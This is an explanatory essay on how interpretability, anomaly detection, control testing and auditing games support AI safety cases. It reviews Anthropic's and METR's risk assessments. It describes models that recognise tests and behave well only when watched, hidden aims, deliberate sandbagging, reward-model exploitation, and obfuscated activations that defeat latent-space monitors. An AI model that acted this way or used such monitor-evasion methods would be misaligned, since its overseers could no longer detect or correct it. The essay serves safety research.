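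Another of the sketches relies on control. It tests the model in staged situations, and "indistinguishable" here means that the model can't tell them apart from real ones. Even perfect staging may not be enough. A model that expects a thousand staged opportunities to do harm and a million real ones can be 99.9% confident that any given opportunity is real. Realism matters less when a red team trains or prompts the model to attack as well as it can, provided the model isn't holding back. The staged situations then only have to be at least as easy to attack as the real ones.

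In October 2025, Anthropic published what it called its first complete safety argument, a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its deployed models. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that drew on hundreds of people and identified nine representative pathways to catastrophe. The plan to base the case on separate arguments about capability, alignment and control proved inadequate. Current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring, so the case couldn't rest only on their being unable to cause harm, and interpretability wasn't strong enough to support the alignment argument on its own. Interpretability has since been one of several sources of evidence.

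### What Redwood Research hoped to do with the tests

Redwood Research proposed more ambitious uses for causal scrubbing than checking explanations by hand. One was automated search, since a computer that can score explanations can also generate thousands of them and keep the best. This proposal has advanced further than Redwood's others. Programs now find circuits, divide a network's weights into pieces and write labels for features, although few of them use full causal scrubbing.

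Automated search also makes a test's faults more dangerous. A person is unlikely to stumble on the false explanation in the hash game, but a search that maximises the score would favour that kind of explanation. The search for image labels, which hardly improved results on photographs, had a milder version of this problem. Researchers therefore need to keep some tests out of the search and use them only on the final result.

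Another proposal was to compare a trusted model with an untrusted one. A developer might want to know whether a strong model it doesn't trust reaches its answers in the same way as a weaker one it considers safe. This research is now called model diffing, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a field of its own. The verbalizers that revealed secret words from differences between activations are an example. These methods are useful for finding changes, but a safety case would need evidence that no important change went unnoticed. The trusted model may also lack any counterpart to the abilities that make the stronger one dangerous.

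The remaining proposal, using explanations to judge arguments about rare failures, is the furthest from practical use. ARC has pursued it, but its results are mainly on untrained networks.

### Detecting when a normal explanation stops working

In mechanistic anomaly detection, researchers explain a model's behaviour on a set of trusted inputs, then check whether the explanation still holds on each new input. If it doesn't, they treat the output with suspicion, even if it looks fine. This means they don't have to explain everything the model might do.

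Paul Christiano (2022) set out the idea in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. For example, an AI system might guard a diamond and predict what a camera in the vault will show. On the trusted inputs, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. On a new input, the system proposes a plan that would leave the camera still showing the diamond, but only because a thief has put a photograph in front of the lens. The system makes the same prediction in both cases, but for different reasons.

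Causal scrubbing could in principle detect the difference as follows:

1. Find an explanation that passes on the trusted inputs, such as that the prediction depends on the diamond's location.
2. For the new input, make the swaps that this explanation permits, taking replacement activations from the trusted inputs.
3. Flag the input if the swaps change the prediction.

In the vault example, the swaps would remove the information about the photograph, so the prediction would change. Interchange interventions and locally consistent abstractions can also be used to assess individual inputs, so either could replace causal scrubbing here.

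The explanation has to be detailed enough to exclude the abnormal mechanism but not so detailed that every new input violates it. If the explanation is only that the prediction depends on the plan, it will cover the photograph too. ARC proposes considering many explanations and flagging an input if *any* of them accounts for the trusted behaviour but fails on the new input. This catches more anomalies but also causes more false alarms.

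The method might even expose a model that behaves well only because it classifies its situation as a test. A full explanation of its good behaviour would include that classification, and would stop applying once the classification changed. A shallower explanation, such as "the model recognises harmful requests and refuses them", could miss this dependence.

Most experiments have used much simpler detectors that don't involve an explanation. A common one records the mean μ and covariance Σ of the activations on trusted inputs, then scores a new activation h by its Mahalanobis distance,

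d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

which is large when h is unusual compared with the normal variation. This can detect that something has changed without identifying the mechanism.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of detection in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. An anomaly detector distinguished the untruthful cases from normal ones with an AUC of 0.95.

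Later results were less consistent. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried a wide range of detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* and found that some worked very well on some tasks but none worked on every model and task. They considered the methods potentially useful where the stakes are low. Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built text datasets closer to the vault example in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), where the measurements all look good but may have been faked. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most datasets but left plenty of room for improvement.

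An adversary can do much more damage. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, searched for inputs that would make a model misbehave while keeping its activations normal enough to get past a monitor. Some monitors for harmful content went from detecting 100% of attacks to detecting none, while 90% of the attacks still worked. A detector that relied on a correct explanation of the mechanism might be harder to fool, but nobody has such an explanation for a large model.

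Even without an adversary, false alarms are a problem when the dangerous event is rare. Suppose a detector checks a million outputs, one of which is dangerous. If it catches 80% of dangerous outputs and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms and have an 80% chance of catching the dangerous output. That many false alarms may be tolerable if a second system can check them with little compute, but not if a person has to check each one.

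### Judging explanations by what they help people find

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the goal of interpretability as something like a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Shlegeris takes the opposing view that explanations should be judged by how useful they are in practical tasks. Barez and colleagues call the first view ambitious interpretability and the second pragmatic interpretability.

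An auditing game is a practical test of this sort. One group trains a model to have a hidden aim, and other groups try to find it. Since the first group knows the aim, the game measures how often a method succeeds, which a faithfulness score doesn't.

That rate determines how reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and an audit finds such aims with probability s and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is

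0.05(1 − s) / [0.05(1 − s) + 0.95].

If s is 90%, a clean audit reduces the chance from 5% to about 0.5%. If s is 15%, the best rate in the game with natural language autoencoders described earlier, it falls only to about 4.3%. Repeating the audit helps only if the later attempts don't fail for the same reasons.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a model about supposed errors in reward models, which score answers during training, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that its training had never rewarded, which suggests it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found this aim. Those three had access to its weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. They used sparse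 autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) allows a better comparison. It contains 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and the models don't reveal these behaviours when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompt the model. Some tools extracted accurate information when tested by themselves but didn't improve the agent's audits, perhaps because it used them badly or misread their output.

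Interpretability looked somewhat better in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), where some models deliberately underperformed. Methods that examined only outputs failed because the models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Classifiers trained on activations were more promising, but not reliable enough for the auditors to tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too.

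The main reason to doubt these games is that success on a planted aim may not carry over to one that develops by itself. Researchers usually plant an aim with a short period of extra training, which may leave an unusually distinct trace. A natural aim might develop gradually over a long training run and be bound up with the model's ordinary abilities. *AuditBench* gives this worry some support, because models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. If the method of planting matters that much, results for planted aims are an uncertain guide to natural ones. Researchers also can plant only the aims they have thought of.

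The argument is weaker when an audit fails. A method that can't find a crude planted aim probably won't reliably find a subtler one, so the games are a good way to rule methods out. They also complement tests of explanations. An audit might suggest that a model flatters users because it expects a grader to reward flattery. Researchers could then swap activations that represent the grader's preferences to check whether that expectation causes the flattery.

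### What Anthropic's risk reports rest on

Anthropic already uses interpretability in its audits, mostly to generate and check suspicions. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview and looked for latents that influenced particular actions. The latents' labels included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic used natural language autoencoders for a similar purpose in the audit of Opus 4.6.

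METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. The model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests, and METR knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. METR was confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about common failures but weak evidence about rare ones, or about a model waiting for a better opportunity.

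Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four kinds of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of the actual training, and the alignment assessment. Together they are more convincing than separately only if they can fail independently. If models can recognise tests, that could undermine both the current assessment and the good record of earlier models. The report acknowledges that models may be aware of being tested more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than expected. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic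 also raised its rating of the overall risk from "very low" to "low".

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't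 change their conclusions.

Part of the evidence missing from a safety argument is how often these methods would find serious misalignment if it were there. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar gap across the industry. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on an alignment benchmark has only learned to do well on benchmarks. High faithfulness scores wouldn't fill this gap, because they measure how well an explanation fits behaviour that researchers have already chosen to study. Detection rates from auditing games would be more relevant, especially if the planted aims came from training like that of the deployed model. Such evidence will be needed more as models become more capable, because it will be harder to argue that they can't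 cause serious harm.
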